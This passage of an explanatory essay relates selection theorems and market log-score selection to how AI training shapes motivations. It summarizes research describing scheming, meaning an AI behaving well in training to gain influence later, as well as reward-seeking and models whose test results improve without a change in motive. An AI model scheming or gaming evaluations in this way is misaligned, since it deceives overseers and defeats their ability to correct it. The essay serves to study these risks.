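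In a different experiment, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) changed the prior and kept the later data fixed. They first trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the models should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed.

### Selection theorems and motivations

In 2021 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed looking for "selection theorems", results about what kinds of agent a selection process tends to produce across many environments. One might show, for example, that successful agents must contain a model of their surroundings or act as if they had consistent goals. Blume and Easley's result fits this description, with a market as the selection process and accurate beliefs as the trait it favours. Market prices show why such theorems could be useful.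 An option's price implies probabilities for the stock's future price, and one reason to take those probabilities seriously is that the traders who set the option's price have survived earlier rounds of betting.

One objection to applying such theorems to AI is that training a neural network is selection without competition. This matters less than it seems to for the log score, which can rank candidates that never interact. The ratio of Ana's wealth to Ben's depends only on the probabilities they gave to what happened, so it would be the same if they bet in separate markets with the same prices.

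Competition matters when candidates change one another's environment. In He and Libgober's market with two firms, a firm with a mistaken model earned more because its rival competed less aggressively. AI systems that train by playing against copies of themselves change one another's environment too, but ordinary training on text has no similar effect, because the next word doesn't depend on what other models predict. Competition can also make an environment more complicated, since each agent has to predict the others, which may create pressure for general reasoning that a fixed set of texts would not.

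*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, describes selection without assuming competition. In its model, selection acts on patterns of computation within one AI, and a pattern gains influence if the behaviour it produces leads training to strengthen it. The essay treats a motivation as a pattern that favours actions expected to bring about some result, and describes three kinds that can all score as highly as possible in training. One is to seek reward, or something closely tied to being selected. Another, called scheming, is to seek some long-term goal and behave well in training to gain influence later. The third is a patchwork of narrower drives and habits that together produce the rewarded behaviour.

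If reward-seeking, scheming and a patchwork of habits all produce the same behaviour in training, their relative odds depend on what the essay calls implicit priors. It compares its account to Bayesian updating. A bias towards simplicity could favour reward-seeking or scheming, since one general motive can replace many special ones. A bias towards speed could favour the patchwork, because habits need less reasoning. A flawed reward may disadvantage the motivation the developer wants, since an AI that follows instructions will sometimes earn less than one that exploits the flaw. But training rarely pushes behaviour to the highest possible reward, so the intended motivation can still win if the prior strongly favours it.

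The essay also argues that scheming is likely because a huge number of long-term goals would lead to it, while few goals amount to seeking reward. But as with Tom and Fay, prior probability matters here, not the number of hypotheses. A thousand goals that each occupy a tiny part of a network's possible weights may together be less likely than one that occupies a large part. Nobody has measured these volumes for motivations. Scherlis and Belrose hope that estimates like theirs could eventually help detect scheming, but have tested them only on much simpler differences.

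Developers add a further stage of selection by testing models on situations outside the training data and changing the training if they dislike the results. This can separate models that looked the same in training, but only if they behave differently in the tests. The essay notes that it works against an AI that openly pursues reward. *From personas to intentions* warns that training could improve a model's test results without changing its motives, and argues for methods that look for evidence about motives in rare and unfamiliar situations.

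A follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, emphasizes that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to very different outcomes in use. It also acknowledges an important omission: an AI may change its motivations by reflecting on them. Hal's belief about the coin is fixed before the first toss, and his later bets follow from it, but an AI that reconsiders its aims after training is harder to describe with a fixed list of hypotheses.

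### AI agents with their own capital

The theorems apply more directly to AI agents that trade with real money and reinvest their profits. An agent that bets on inaccurate probabilities has less to bet with next time, however its developers trained it. The agents coexist, as traders do, and each one's wealth is the result of all its past gains and losses.

The owners' decisions can still change the outcome. If one owner withdraws 5% of an agent's capital every year and another withdraws nothing, the first agent must gain about 0.051 more a year in log-wealth from better bets to keep up. Patience trades off against accuracy here as it does for traders, except that the owner does the spending. Owners weaken selection when they give fresh money to losing agents and speed it up when they copy winners, though they may copy agents that were only lucky.

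Selection also works only if agents disagree. If many agents run on the same model, they will make similar forecasts and similar bets, and their relative wealth will hardly change even if they are all wrong. Trading also doesn't reveal what an agent would do with the money. Two agents that place identical bets and reinvest everything grow equally rich, even if one would eventually spend its wealth in a way its owner never intended.
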